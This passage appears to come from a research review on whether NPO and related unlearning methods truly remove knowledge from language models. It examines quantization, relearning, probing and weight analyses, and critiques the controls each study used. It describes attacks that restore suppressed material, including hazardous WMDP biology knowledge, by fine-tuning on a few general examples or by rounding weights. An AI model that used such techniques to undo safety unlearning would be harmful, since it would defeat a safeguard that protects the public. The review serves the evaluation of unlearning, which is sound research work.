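| NPO with KLR | 6.3 → 39.4 | 51.8 → 52.2 | 0.0 → 49.2 | 23.3 → 36.0 |
| SimNPO | 8.0 → 37.6 | 45.8 → 48.8 | 0.0 → 71.3 | 0.0 → 34.0 |

NPO with KLR on Books is the clearest example in these experiments. Before rounding, the model recited nothing from the novels, answered questions about them somewhat worse than the retrained model, and scored 67.7 on the retain set, close to the retrained model's 68.7. By these scores, it seemed to have forgotten the books with almost no other damage. At 4 bits, its VerbMem was 49.2, about three and a half times the rounded retrained model's. That lead is 44% of the original model's, well short of a full return but far too large for rounding alone to explain.

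SimNPO, which drops the comparison with the original model, did worse. It scored zero on both Books measures before rounding, but afterward its lead in VerbMem was 72% of the original model's.

The News results have the same problem as the earlier experiment. Before rounding, both NPO with KLR and SimNPO still answered questions about the articles far better than the retrained model, so their KnowMem had little room to rise. Only their recitation had dropped substantially, and it returned after rounding. Di Gennaro and colleagues don't give retain-set scores at 4 bits for these models, so it is unclear from their table whether rounding also repaired other damage, as it did for Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

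### Tests in which little or nothing came back

The effect is much weaker outside MUSE. Fan, Wang and colleagues also unlearned hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. After NPO, the model scored 28% on WMDP and 46% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, whether it ran at full precision, 8 bits or 4 bits.

That might mean that NPO had removed the knowledge, but the model's general abilities were also damaged. A different unlearning method in the same experiment left the MMLU score at 60%, and the one NPO answer that Fan, Wang and colleagues print in full is a meaningless string repeated over and over. They chose learning rates between one and five times the rate in the original MUSE experiment, so training may have moved the weights further. Rounding didn't restore the general abilities either. On News it had restored both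 those abilities and the forgotten text, which suggests that here it didn't undo the update at all. If so, the test doesn't show whether the knowledge is still there.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports similar TOFU scores for NPO at 8 and 4 bits on small Llama models. Since 8-bit rounding had little effect on MUSE, this suggests that 4-bit rounding also has little effect.

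A small, informal experiment from 2026 compared rounding with other ways of compressing a Llama model with 1 billion weights that had unlearned 10% of TOFU. NPO had lowered the average probability of the correct answers from 0.881 to 0.209, compared with 0.116 in the retrained model. Rounding to 4 bits raised the unlearned model's probability to 0.353, about a fifth of the way back to the original, without harming its other abilities. But in 20 answers that the experimenter read, none of the forgotten names, titles or awards reappeared. A correct answer can become more probable and still not appear if another answer remains more probable.

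Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, recovered more than rounding did. With 20% of the weights at zero, NPO's answer probability moved 42% of the way back to the original model's, but the facts again did not appear in the answers. With half or more of the weights at zero, the model stopped working. SimNPO recovered no more than 3% under any compression that left the model usable, although it had recovered much more on Books. Each setting had only one run, and NPO started with a higher answer probability than SimNPO, so the difference between the two methods may be partly due to how much each had forgotten before compression.

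Khan and Sohel also tested NPO on TOFU, but their result can't show whether rounding brings facts back, because NPO had not made their model forget the answers. Its accuracy on the forget set was 0.636 before rounding and 0.613 after.

Khan and Sohel's other results show that the details of the rounding matter. They trained adapters, small sets of additional weights that modify a model while its main weights stay fixed, and simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapters. Models trained with several of the unlearning methods then partly recovered the answers they had forgotten. With GA, for instance, accuracy rose from 0.028 to 0.262. They then merged the adapters into the main weights of some of these models and applied a common 4-bit format called NF4. None of the forgotten answers came back, and accuracy with GA fell from 0.070 to 0.014. NF4 places more of its 16 values near zero, where most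 weights lie, so a small update to such a weight is more likely to change its rounded value. This may be one reason why the return is weaker. They did not run this check on NPO, and no experiment here compares NF4 with evenly spaced rounding on the same NPO model.

The TOFU and MUSE experiments also differ in model size, length of the forgotten texts and training settings. Nobody has varied these one at a time for NPO, so it is unclear why whole passages return in one case and hardly any answers in the other.

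### What the test measures

The rounding test mainly measures how close the new weights are to the old ones. When training has moved most weights by much less than a rounding step, rounding can produce nearly the same model as rounding the original would, with the original's knowledge restored. Such a recovery is strong evidence of suppression. The NPO models that had stopped producing the Harry Potter passages still contained them.

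Failure to recover a text is much weaker evidence of removal. A developer can make a model pass this test by moving its weights further, and the model may still retain the fact. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained selected parts of the model at ten times the usual learning rate, NPO with GDR recited nothing from the novels, even at 4 bits. Before rounding, however, it answered questions about them slightly better than the retrained model did. The weights had moved too far for rounding to undo the change, but this doesn't show whether the passages were gone.

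## How quickly does an NPO-trained model relearn, and from what data?

Rounding the weights brings a text back only when unlearning has changed them very little, but relearning tests don't have this limitation. Researchers briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and check whether the forgotten facts return. After NPO, they often return within a few dozen training steps. In one experiment, fine-tuning on ten examples from a general biology dataset restored about two thirds of the accuracy that the model had lost through NPO on hazardous biology questions. The interpretation of such a result depends mainly on whether the model could have learned the answers from the fine-tuning data.

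### Three kinds of relearning data

Suppose NPO has made a model forget Al-Kuwaiti's books, and a researcher wants to know whether *Le Petit Sultan* is still in the weights. The most direct test is to fine-tune the model on the forgotten facts, including the answer that names this book. The model will soon give the title, but a model retrained from scratch without those facts would also give it after the same fine-tuning, so a correct answer doesn't show that the title was still in the weights. Relearning speed might show this if the NPO model needs fewer steps than the retrained model, which is why the test needs the retrained model as a control.

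The researcher could instead fine-tune on other facts from the forget set, such as text that mentions *Promise by the Seine* but never *Le Petit Sultan*. Related public text is another option. For a forgotten passage of Harry Potter, that could be a general description of the main characters. Neither kind of data contains the words the researcher is looking for. If the model then produces them, and nobody could plausibly guess them, they must have come from its weights.

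In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) state this condition in terms of mutual information, which Deeb and Roger also use to define removal. They consider unlearning to have failed if fine-tuning on data that has little or no mutual information with the target knowledge can recover a significant part of it. It is hard to be certain that a text contains no hints about the target knowledge, so the retrained model is a useful control here too.

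In some experiments, researchers fine-tune the model on part of the forget set and then test it on the whole set, so the score combines facts that were in the fine-tuning data with facts that were not.

### Relearning the forgotten facts themselves

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, tested relearning directly. They used NPO and several other methods to make Llama-2-7B forget 10% of TOFU, fine-tuned each resulting model on the same 400 question-answer pairs, and plotted how fast ROUGE rose on those questions. They also fine-tuned the retrained model in the same way, which most relearning studies of NPO don't do. ROUGE rose rapidly for the NPO and GA models and more slowly for the retrained model.

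The comparison is the right one, and the result fits the idea that NPO left some knowledge in the model, but the two models started from different scores. Before relearning, ROUGE on the forget set was 0.286 for the NPO model and 0.381 for the retrained model, compared with 0.908 for the original. The plot shows only each model's gain from its starting score. If both models reached the original's score in the same number of steps, the NPO model would gain 0.62 and the retrained model 0.53, so the NPO curve would be steeper.

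The NPO model was also badly damaged. About 24% of its answers to forget-set questions were gibberish, and its ROUGE on the retain set had fallen from 0.901 to 0.318. Fine-tuning on 400 well-formed answers would repair some of that damage, raising ROUGE as the model went back to writing normal sentences. The retrained model had no such damage. The GA model's answers were all gibberish before relearning, so much of its rapid gain probably came from recovering the ability to answer at all.

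Lu and colleagues used the experiment to support their own method, DareU, which rewards the model for answers that a classifier can't trace to the forget set. The DareU model relearned more slowly than the NPO model, but DareU too had done less damage, with a retain-set ROUGE of 0.797 and gibberish in only 4% of answers. The NPO model may therefore have relearned faster partly because it had more damage to repair. Testing retain-set questions at each stage of relearning would have given some idea of how much this contributed.

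### Relearning from part of the forget set

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on only a small subset of the forget set. They trained for 75 steps, with four examples per step on MUSE News and eight on TOFU. For TOFU, they used an entailment score, the percentage of answers that a separate language model judged to imply the correct answer. The table gives each score before and after relearning. It also includes RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal states on forget-set text instead of lowering the probability of its answers.

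| Model | News: VerbMem | News: KnowMem | TOFU: entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 | 18.6 → 20.4 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 | 15.6 → 22.4 |
| GA with GDR | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 | 22.4 → 31.9 |
| RMU | not tested | not tested | 17.4 → 26.4 |

On News, the NPO model's VerbMem rose from almost zero to 41.5, nearly three quarters of the original model's score. MUSE's retrained model scores about 21, but Reisizadeh and colleagues did not put a retrained model through the same 75 steps of fine-tuning. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the NPO model's 41-point rise is recovered memory and how much is new learning, so the rise isn't clear evidence of suppression. Two other results suggest that the control matters a great deal. SimNPO and GA with GDR both finished far above the original model, which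 recovered memory alone can't explain. The fine-tuning must have taught these models some of the tested text or made them better at reciting news articles in general, and it may have done the same for the NPO model.

This objection applies less to the KnowMem result because no model ended with a higher score than the original. But NPO's score rose by only 8.8 points, and as in the rounding experiments on News, the model had not properly forgotten the content before relearning.

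On TOFU, relearning restored only 1.8 of the 8.1 points that NPO had removed. This could indicate real removal, since the same relearning restored almost everything RMU had removed. It could also mean that 75 steps were too few for this model. The experiment didn't include a retrained model as a control. If such a model's score would also have risen by 1.8 points, the NPO model showed no recovery. NPO had removed less than a third of the original model's score, so the NPO model could still answer most of what the original could before relearning began.

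The same table casts doubt on Fan and colleagues' claim that SimNPO, their variant of NPO, resists relearning better than NPO does. They unlearned 5% of TOFU, then fine-tuned for three passes on a fifth of the forget set, either the 40 shortest answers or 40 random ones. SimNPO's forget quality stayed higher than NPO's and declined more slowly. NPO did worse with the shortest answers, which fits Fan and colleagues' earlier finding that it forgets short answers less well. But in Reisizadeh and colleagues' results, SimNPO regained more than NPO on two of the three measures: 65 points against 41 on VerbMem, and 6.8 against 1.8 on TOFU. On KnowMem it regained less, 5.6 points against 8.8.

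SimNPO's advantage therefore depends on the test, and the way Fan and colleagues measured it is also flawed. Forget quality covers all 200 questions in the forget set, including the 40 that the model was just fine-tuned on. Suppose a retrained model went through the same fine-tuning and learned only those 40 answers. Its truth ratios on them would fall, which could open a gap of up to 40/200, or 0.2, between its distribution and the reference distribution. With 200 questions on each side, a gap of 0.2 gives a p-value below 0.001, far under the threshold of 0.05. The model could therefore appear to have remembered the other 160 answers, even though it never knew them. Fan and colleagues did not run this control, so the decline in forget quality doesn't show that either method had left facts in the weights.

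### Relearning from text that lacks the answers

The *Le Petit Sultan* test, designed by Hu, Fu and colleagues for *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, avoids this problem by keeping the tested titles out of the fine-tuning data. They trained the small model Phi-1.5 to forget ten TOFU authors, fine-tuned it on question-answer pairs that mentioned only one book by each author, and then asked it for the others. After 30 fine-tuning steps, the model gave a missing title in 40% of cases. They also fine-tuned a control Phi-1.5, which had never trained on TOFU, on the same pairs, and it never produced a missing title.

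With more fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to 30% after 48 steps and 20% after 60. In one run, the model answered "Le Petit Sultan" after 30 steps, but after 48 it answered "Promise by the River Algiers", a made-up title that resembles the one it was fine-tuned on. A researcher who checked only the last step could have concluded that "Le Petit Sultan" had been removed from the model.

This is a well-controlled demonstration of suppression, but it used GA for unlearning. In their closest equivalent for NPO, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it had memorized them, then unlearned the same paragraphs. The relearning text was a general description of Harry, Ron and Hermione, written by GPT-4, with no sentences from the excerpt. To test the model, they took 15 passages of 80 words from the excerpt, gave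 the model the first half of each and compared its continuation with the real one.

Unlearning had greatly reduced the overlap between the models' output and the real text. Fine-tuning on the character descriptions raised it again, most of all for the models unlearned with GA and NPO. In one example, the prompt ended just before Hermione's name, and the relearned model supplied the name and the next 17 words of the novel. It could have learned the name from the descriptions, but not the words that followed. In another example, it failed to continue the passage but produced fragments from elsewhere in the excerpt.

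A control Llama-2-7B that had not memorized the excerpt scored 0.145 on overlap before training on the character descriptions and 0.141 afterward, so the descriptions alone did not increase overlap. Llama 2's original training data may well have included the novels, but the control model would have had the same advantage. With only 15 passages, the experiment can't give a precise rate of recovery, but it does show that NPO had left some of the memorized wording in the model.

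### Hazardous knowledge

Hu and colleagues also tested NPO on WMDP, using Zephyr-7B. For relearning, they used general paragraphs that GPT-4 wrote from public articles on topics related to 15 of the benchmark's questions. A filter removed any paragraph that contained an answer. They then tested the model on 70 randomly drawn questions, at least 55 of which were not among those 15. They removed the multiple-choice options, let the model write its own answers, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 10.

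In one version of the experiment, Hu and colleagues applied NPO through LoRA, a common type of adapter. The average grade was 5.92 before unlearning, 1 after it and 5.08 after relearning. With gradient ascent (GA) in the same setup, the grade rose from 1.67 after unlearning to 5.2 after relearning. They found that unlearning through LoRA is especially easy to reverse, but relearning also restored most of the answer quality when unlearning had changed all of the model's weights.

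The experiment did not give the same fine-tuning to a model without the hazardous knowledge, and no such version of Zephyr exists. This weakens the result because the grades don't measure knowledge alone. The NPO model averaged 1, the lowest possible grade, so practically every answer received that grade, which suggests that the model had stopped writing usable answers on these topics. The grade reflects how well an answer deals with the question, so a fluent, relevant answer without the key fact could score well above 1. Some of the rise from 1 to 5.08 must therefore be recovered fluency, and we can't read it as the recovery of 83% of the lost knowledge.

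Multiple-choice questions are useful here because a model can choose the right option even if it can't write a sentence. When Hu and colleagues applied relearning to a model trained with RMU, its accuracy on WMDP rose from 31% to 48%, close to the original 52%, while the grade for its written answers barely changed, from 1.89 to 2.24. Łucki and colleagues used multiple-choice accuracy to test NPO on the same base model, Zephyr-7B. They also tested a model given ordinary safety training, which teaches it to refuse such questions. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions.

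| Training | Before relearning | After 5 forget-set examples | After 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with a retain term | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

The retain set covers general biology and, by design, doesn't overlap with the hazardous material. Ten examples from it brought the NPO model 66% of the way back to the original model's accuracy. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

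This experiment also lacks a control model, but that weakens the conclusion much less. The test has 1,273 questions, and ten general examples can't teach the answers to hundreds of them. The NPO model could also still answer multiple-choice questions before relearning. It scored 52.1% on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and relearning changed that score by less than two points. The extra correct answers must therefore have come mostly from knowledge already in the weights.

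A control model that had never seen the hazardous documents would still help show what kind of knowledge came back. It might answer some of the questions from general biology and so score above the 25% expected from guessing. NPO may also have suppressed some of that general knowledge, which relearning would then restore along with the rest. The control would matter most for the result with 1,000 examples, which is enough text to teach a model some biology.

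Łucki and colleagues write that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning" because it withstood their attacks better than RMU and refusal training did. The table supports that comparison, but slower recovery doesn't show that NPO removed the knowledge, since training on 1,000 examples without the answers brings all of it back. Some of NPO's resistance may come from the general damage it did to the model, which was greater than RMU's. RMU left MMLU accuracy at 57.1%, against 58.1% for the original model. Deeb and Roger found that RMU and two other methods also fail when the relearning data consists of unrelated facts from the forget set.

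### Why one fact can bring back another

Hu and colleagues attribute these recoveries to associations between different parts of a text, which they argue remain after unlearning lowers the probability of each token. An answer's log-probability is a sum with one term for each token in its context. GA lowers every term, and NPO does the same, scaled by the weight $W$. If later training makes the first part of the text likely again, the model may go on to produce the rest.

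They illustrated this with a simple experiment on unlearning in general, not NPO in particular. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on lists of common first names until it had memorized them. In some lists, the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared several times. They made the model unlearn these lists until it never produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off right after "Anthony", so that "Mark" never followed "Anthony" in the text. Finally, they gave the model 100 new sequences of names ending in "Anthony" and measured how likely it was to continue with "Mark".

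As "Anthony" became more probable during relearning, "Mark" did too, although no training step had targeted "Mark". The table shows how often the model produced the pair after 7, 12 and 17 relearning steps, grouped by how many times the pair had been repeated.

| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
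| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

A Llama-2-7B that had never trained on the lists produced no pairs after the same relearning, so the unlearned model must have kept some trace of the link between the two names. The trace was stronger when the pair had occurred more often. If the same holds for real text, facts that appeared many times in training should return sooner than facts that appeared once. The zeros for a pair that appeared only once are weaker evidence, because the test sequences were new. After a single occurrence, even the original model may not have learned to follow "Anthony" with "Mark" in an unfamiliar list, in which case relearning had nothing to restore.

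Hu and colleagues also varied the relearning text. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in 100% of cases, and a list of English women's names, which contained neither name, restored it in 20%. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it in 9%, the same as gibberish. Training on the word "Anthony" is therefore not enough. The context has to resemble the forgotten lists, and when it does, the model recovers the pair in some cases even without "Anthony".

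This suggests a somewhat different explanation from theirs. Unlearning may have taught the model to avoid a whole type of text, here lists of English names. Relearning on similar text may then undo that avoidance for all such text, including pairs that the relearning text leaves out. A WMDP experiment with GA shows the same pattern. Relearning on related general text raised multiple-choice accuracy from 25% to 48% with English text and to 44% with German text, while gibberish had no effect. The German text shared almost no wording with the English questions, so the gain must have come from the subject matter.

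## What is left inside the model?

Relearning changes the weights, so it can be hard to tell whether knowledge was already in the model or came from the new training. Another approach is to examine what the unlearned model computes on the way to an answer, without training it further. Several groups have done this with NPO models and found traces of the knowledge NPO was meant to remove. Most had no retrained model for comparison, and some of their measures would give similar results whether or not that knowledge was still there.

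### From hidden states to words

Llama-2-7B passes a text through 32 layers. After each layer it has a hidden state for every token, a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the next layer reads and updates. After the last of these layers, a separate output layer turns the hidden state $R$ into a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The scores are $V = WR + b$, where $W$ is a large table of weights and $b$ a list of fixed offsets that some models omit. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

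$$P(i)=\frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}.$$

The NPO loss doesn't measure hidden states directly, so the state at layer 20 might still identify *Le Petit Sultan* while the later layers turn the answer into a made-up title. Researchers look for such information with probes, small models trained to read it out of hidden states.

### What the output layer can ignore

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a theorem about how a fact could remain in the last hidden state without affecting the output. It relies on softmax probabilities depending only on the differences between scores. For example, scores of 5, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 7, 5 and 3. If a change in the hidden state adds the same amount to every score, the output doesn't change.

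Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and an output layer uses them to choose between "2004" and "2005". It scores "2004" as $2a+b$ and "2005" as $a+b$. Only $a$ affects the choice, because $b$ adds equally to both scores. Suppose also that $b$ is 1 when the right answer is 2005 and −1 when it is 2004. The model then favours "2004" as long as $a$ is positive, but anyone who reads $b$ can tell which answer is right.

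The theorem generalizes this. Let $v$ be a direction in the space of hidden states, and suppose that moving one unit along it changes all scores by the same amount, give or take at most $\varepsilon$. Let $S$ be the fact, $Z$ the next token that the model produces, and $C$ the text it has read so far. Each fact has an average position $\mu_S$ along $v$, with random variation of variance $\tau^2$ around it. Under their assumptions,

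$$I(S;R)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $N(\mu_S)$, the entropy power, measures how widely the positions of different facts spread out. The first bound concerns the hidden state and doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. The second concerns the output and falls to zero when $\varepsilon$ does. A model could therefore give nothing away in its output while its hidden state still identifies the fact.

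This proves that such a model is possible, but not that NPO produces one. To show that NPO does, someone would have to find the direction that encodes a forgotten fact in an NPO model and measure how strongly the output layer responds to it. Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the suppression mainly to an insensitive output layer, but they did not make this measurement. A real output layer might not ignore any direction completely, because an ignored direction would have to shift all 32,000 scores equally.

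The second bound also shows less than it appears to, because it doesn't distinguish an unlearned model from one that still answers. It measures how much the output reveals about the fact to someone who already has the text $C$. But the model computes its hidden state from $C$ alone, so once $C$ is fixed, the sampled token can't add any information about $S$. By this measure, even the original model, which outputs every fact, leaks nothing. This doesn't affect the point about softmax.

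### Reading the layers one by one

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested actual NPO models by training a separate probe on each layer's hidden states. Each probe starts as a copy of the model's output layer, and the rest of the model stays fixed. They trained each probe on the correct answers to 80% of the forget-set questions, then tested it on the other 20%. The probes write out their answers, which makes this a harder test for the unlearned model than earlier probes that only chose among multiple-choice options.

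They tested NPO and SimNPO on all three benchmarks. For TOFU, they used the 10% task and a Llama model with 1 billion weights. For MUSE News, they used 100 passages and 100 questions with Llama-2-7B. For WMDP, they rewrote the biology questions to require free-text answers from Zephyr-7B, and another language model graded how much hazardous knowledge each answer contained.

They present the results as curves across the layers and describe them in words, without listing a value for each layer:

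- On MUSE News, the probes recovered a significant amount of the articles' wording at several layers, for NPO and SimNPO alike. NPO's own output contained almost none of it.
- On questions about the same articles, the probes did better than the models' own output in the final layers.
- On WMDP, both methods scored close to zero at the output, but the probes recovered substantial hazardous content.
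- On TOFU, the hidden states revealed more than the output for almost all the methods they tested.

One example comes from a news article about Elton John. The question is in which year, according to him, Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party for him and David Furnish. The NPO model's output was "2004" and the SimNPO model's was "2000", but a probe on layer 28 of each model gave the correct answer, "2005". (Layers are numbered from 0, so the last one is layer 31.)

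The "2005" at layer 28 may not have come from the article, although it looks like a fact that three more layers of computation had hidden. John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, one of the best-known in Britain, and Llama-2-7B could have learned that date in its original training. Because a stag party comes shortly before the ceremony, a model that never trained on the article might also contain "2005" at layer 28. The example would be stronger if only the article could have supplied the answer.

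### What a probe can learn by itself

Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the probes with the unlearned model's output and with the original model. They don't train the same probes on a model retrained without the forget set, so it is unclear how much of the recovered information came from training on that set.

The probes are large. A copy of Llama-2-7B's output layer has about 131 million weights, and on MUSE News each probe learned from only 80 passages or questions. A probe could easily memorize those, but it can't score well by memorizing alone because it is tested on the other 20%. It can still learn things in training that help it on the test questions. In TOFU, answers about the same author often repeat a genre, a place or a book title, and if the split is random, about 16 of each author's 20 questions go into training. A probe could learn from those 16 answers that an author writes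 French historical fiction, and so correctly answer a test question about the author's genre.

Training the probe is in effect relearning from part of the forget set, restricted to the output layer. The unlearned model's own output layer has had no such training, so the probe has an advantage even if both receive the same information. The training may also make up for some of the damage from NPO, since the probe can learn from 80 correct answers what an answer should look like.

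On MUSE News, the NPO model's output scored far lower on VerbMem than the retrained model's output. A probe on the NPO model could therefore score much higher than that model's output and still recover nothing that a retrained model lacks. To show leftover memory, the probe would have to score higher on the NPO model than an identical probe does on the retrained model.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *LUMOS* how much a probe's score can vary even when the model hasn't stored the facts being tested. They studied OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, so they could check what the models had seen. They trained a linear probe, the simplest kind, on the hidden states of the largest model, which has 32 billion weights. The probe scored 51 out of 100 on questions about events after the model's release. It scored 70 when the prompt also contained five example questions, though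 the model could not have known the answers in either case.

They also found a gap between internal states and output in models that had not undergone unlearning. For rare facts from the training data, the internal measure reached 84% and the behavioural measure 54%. A model can therefore fail to state a fact it encodes even when no one has tried to suppress it. Researchers can attribute such a gap to NPO only if they know how large it was before unlearning.

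In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) include the missing control in their measure. They use activation patching, which means copying hidden states from one model into another as both process the same text, to see how the prediction changes. They use the retrained model to find which layers of the original model encode a fact, then measure how much of it the unlearned model has lost in those layers, on a scale from 0 to 1. They score only the words that state the fact, such as a name, because any fluent model can predict the rest of the sentence. The method doesn't train a probe, which could itself learn the answer. They developed the method on the 10% TOFU task with a 1-billion-weight Llama model, the same setting as the TOFU probes above.

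### Do the stored vectors change?

Instead of reading hidden states, a researcher can look at the weights that produce them. Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which adds stored information to each token's hidden state. The output of the feed-forward block is a weighted sum,

$$o=\sum_j m_j v_j,$$

where the vectors $v_j$ are part of the model's weights and the activations $m_j$ depend on the text. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, searched for vectors that correspond to a single concept. They multiplied each $v_j$ by the output layer's weights to see which tokens it makes more likely. One vector in layer 20 of Llama-2-7B-chat, for example, promotes "Harry", "Hog", "Vol" and "wand".

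They collected 285 such concept vectors, 105 in Llama and 180 in OLMo-7B. To confirm that the model uses them, they added random noise to one vector at a time. They kept a vector only if the noise substantially changed answers about its concept while answers about other concepts stayed similar.

Hong and colleagues then made the models unlearn each concept and checked whether its vector had changed. The table shows the results for Llama. Token overlap compares the 200 tokens that the vector promotes most before and after unlearning, and 1 means the tokens are the same. The last two columns use BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of the model's answers matches its earlier answers, and 1 means they are identical. For comparison, the bottom row shows what happened when they damaged the concept vector directly, by adding noise and then applying GA to that vector alone.

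| Method | Distance the vector moved | Token overlap | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.006 | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| NPO with KLR | 0.007 | 0.980 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| NPO with KLR, feed-forward weights only | 0.012 | 0.983 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| GA | 0.004 | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Direct damage to the vector | 6.429 | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

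NPO changed the model's answers drastically but barely changed its concept vectors. It moved them about a thousandth as far as damaging them directly did, and they still promoted almost the same tokens, with an overlap of 0.959 on OLMo. The vectors stayed nearly the same even when Hong and colleagues let NPO change only the group of weights that contains them. The researchers conclude that existing methods suppress knowledge without erasing it.

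That is convincing for the information in these vectors, but it is less clear what it means for everything the model knows about Harry Potter. After the vector was destroyed, the model's answers about the concept still had an overlap of 0.462 with its earlier answers, so the model must hold much of its knowledge elsewhere. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that facts may also be stored in parts of the model they didn't examine, such as the attention blocks, and that NPO may have changed those parts.

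Training at a low learning rate should also produce only a small movement, whatever the training achieves. Measuring one vector at a time can't show whether many such small changes together have destroyed a fact. The drop in the answer scores is ambiguous too, because BLEU penalizes any change in wording and NPO lowered the scores on unrelated concepts almost as much.

A further experiment examined how strongly models still used the vectors after unlearning with GA plus a retain term or with direct preference optimization (DPO), the preference-training method from which NPO derives. It did not test NPO. The average activation of the concept vectors was 2.50 in the original Llama model and 1.42 after DPO. Two prompts designed to get around unlearning raised the DPO figure to 2.03 and 2.16. This fits suppression, since DPO had reduced the use of vectors that were still there. However, the same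 prompts raised the original model's activations by a similar proportion, to 3.34 and 3.58, so the increase doesn't show that they specifically reversed the unlearning.

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tests the same idea by restoring parts of the original model. When the researchers copied feed-forward activations and the state of the attention components from the original into the unlearned model, its output about the forgotten subject largely returned. They conclude that unlearning by fine-tuning changes how a model retrieves knowledge, a claim about fine-tuning methods as a group. However, the restored parts may themselves carry some of the answer, so the experiment shows that the rest of the unlearned model can still turn the original's signals into the right words, but not that the unlearned model still holds enough information to produce those signals.

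### Neurons that work against the answer

If NPO leaves the stored facts in place, something else in the model must keep them out of the output. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for it among individual neurons, by which they mean single numbers within the attention and feed-forward computations. They score each neuron's influence on the answer $y$ to a question $x$ by multiplying its value $h$ by the gradient of the answer's probability:

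$$A=h\times\frac{\partial P(y|x)}{\partial h}.$$

A neuron's score is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely. A neuron with a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.05 has a score of 0.1. If unlearning erased the fact, the positive scores should shrink. If it only hid the fact, the positive scores should stay about the same while the negative scores become more negative.

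Yang and colleagues tested unlearning on Llama-3.2 with 3 billion weights, which had to forget 5% of FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about celebrities. They compared every neuron's influence before and after unlearning, then added up the largest changes in each direction. In most of the unlearned models, negative influence grew much more than positive influence shrank. They call the neurons that gain this negative influence spurious unlearning neurons, and argue that later training can disrupt them and let the forgotten facts return.

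The SSIUU paper plots a pair of curves for each method but gives no values for NPO's, so the size of the effect for NPO is uncertain. It does report how stable NPO's influence scores were when the unlearned model was fine-tuned on a tenth of the forget set. The scores before and after this relearning had a correlation of 0.87 for NPO, 0.73 for GA and 0.99 for SSIUU, the paper's own method, which penalizes growth in negative influence. NPO was also among the methods that relearned least. This suggests that NPO's changes were harder to disturb than GA's, but not that the supporting neurons had lost the fact. The paper left NPO out on TOFU because the model collapsed.

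This way of counting changes may also exaggerate the hiding. The gradient of a token's probability $P$ with respect to its logit is $P(1-P)$, which is about 0.02 when $P$ is 0.98 and 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5. If unlearning lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.5, positive and negative influence scores could both grow about thirteenfold, even if every neuron functions as before.

Their measure would treat such growth as suppression because it counts only decreases in positive influence and only increases in negative influence. If all scores grew by the same factor, it would register no loss of support and a large rise in opposition. They found that positive influence also grew in a model trained using GA with a retain term. They describe this as surprising, but it would be expected from this effect. It is unclear how much of the overall result the effect explains. Using the gradient of the log-probability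 would reduce the problem, and a retrained model would show what the scores look like when the fact is absent.

Another result in the same study shows a hidden answer more clearly, though for GA with a retain term rather than NPO. Yang and colleagues applied the output layer directly to the hidden states of earlier layers and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a random wrong one. In a model without the fact, the right answer should be more probable about half the time. In layers 18 to 27 of the unlearned model, it was more probable only about 20% of the time, so choosing the less probable answer would be correct about 80% of the time. NPO could leave the same kind of clue because it can also push an answer's probability below its level in the retrained model.

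### The geometry of a known concept

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a way to detect knowledge without training a probe or generating text. They take a question and its answer and write a second version with the names replaced, so that Harry Potter becomes Alex Ryden and Hogwarts becomes Crystal Academy. They then subtract the hidden state for the altered version from the hidden state for the original. This should largely cancel out the sentence structure, leaving a vector for whatever the model associates with the real names.

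They hypothesize that these difference vectors point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the concept and scatter if it doesn't. To measure this, they divide the questions into ten batches, average the vectors in each, and compute the mean squared distance between the ten directions. This distance is 0 for identical directions and 2 for perpendicular ones. In Llama-2-7B, it was 0.80 for Harry Potter and 1.54 for TOFU's invented authors, who were not in the model's training data. Ten models all showed more scatter on TOFU.

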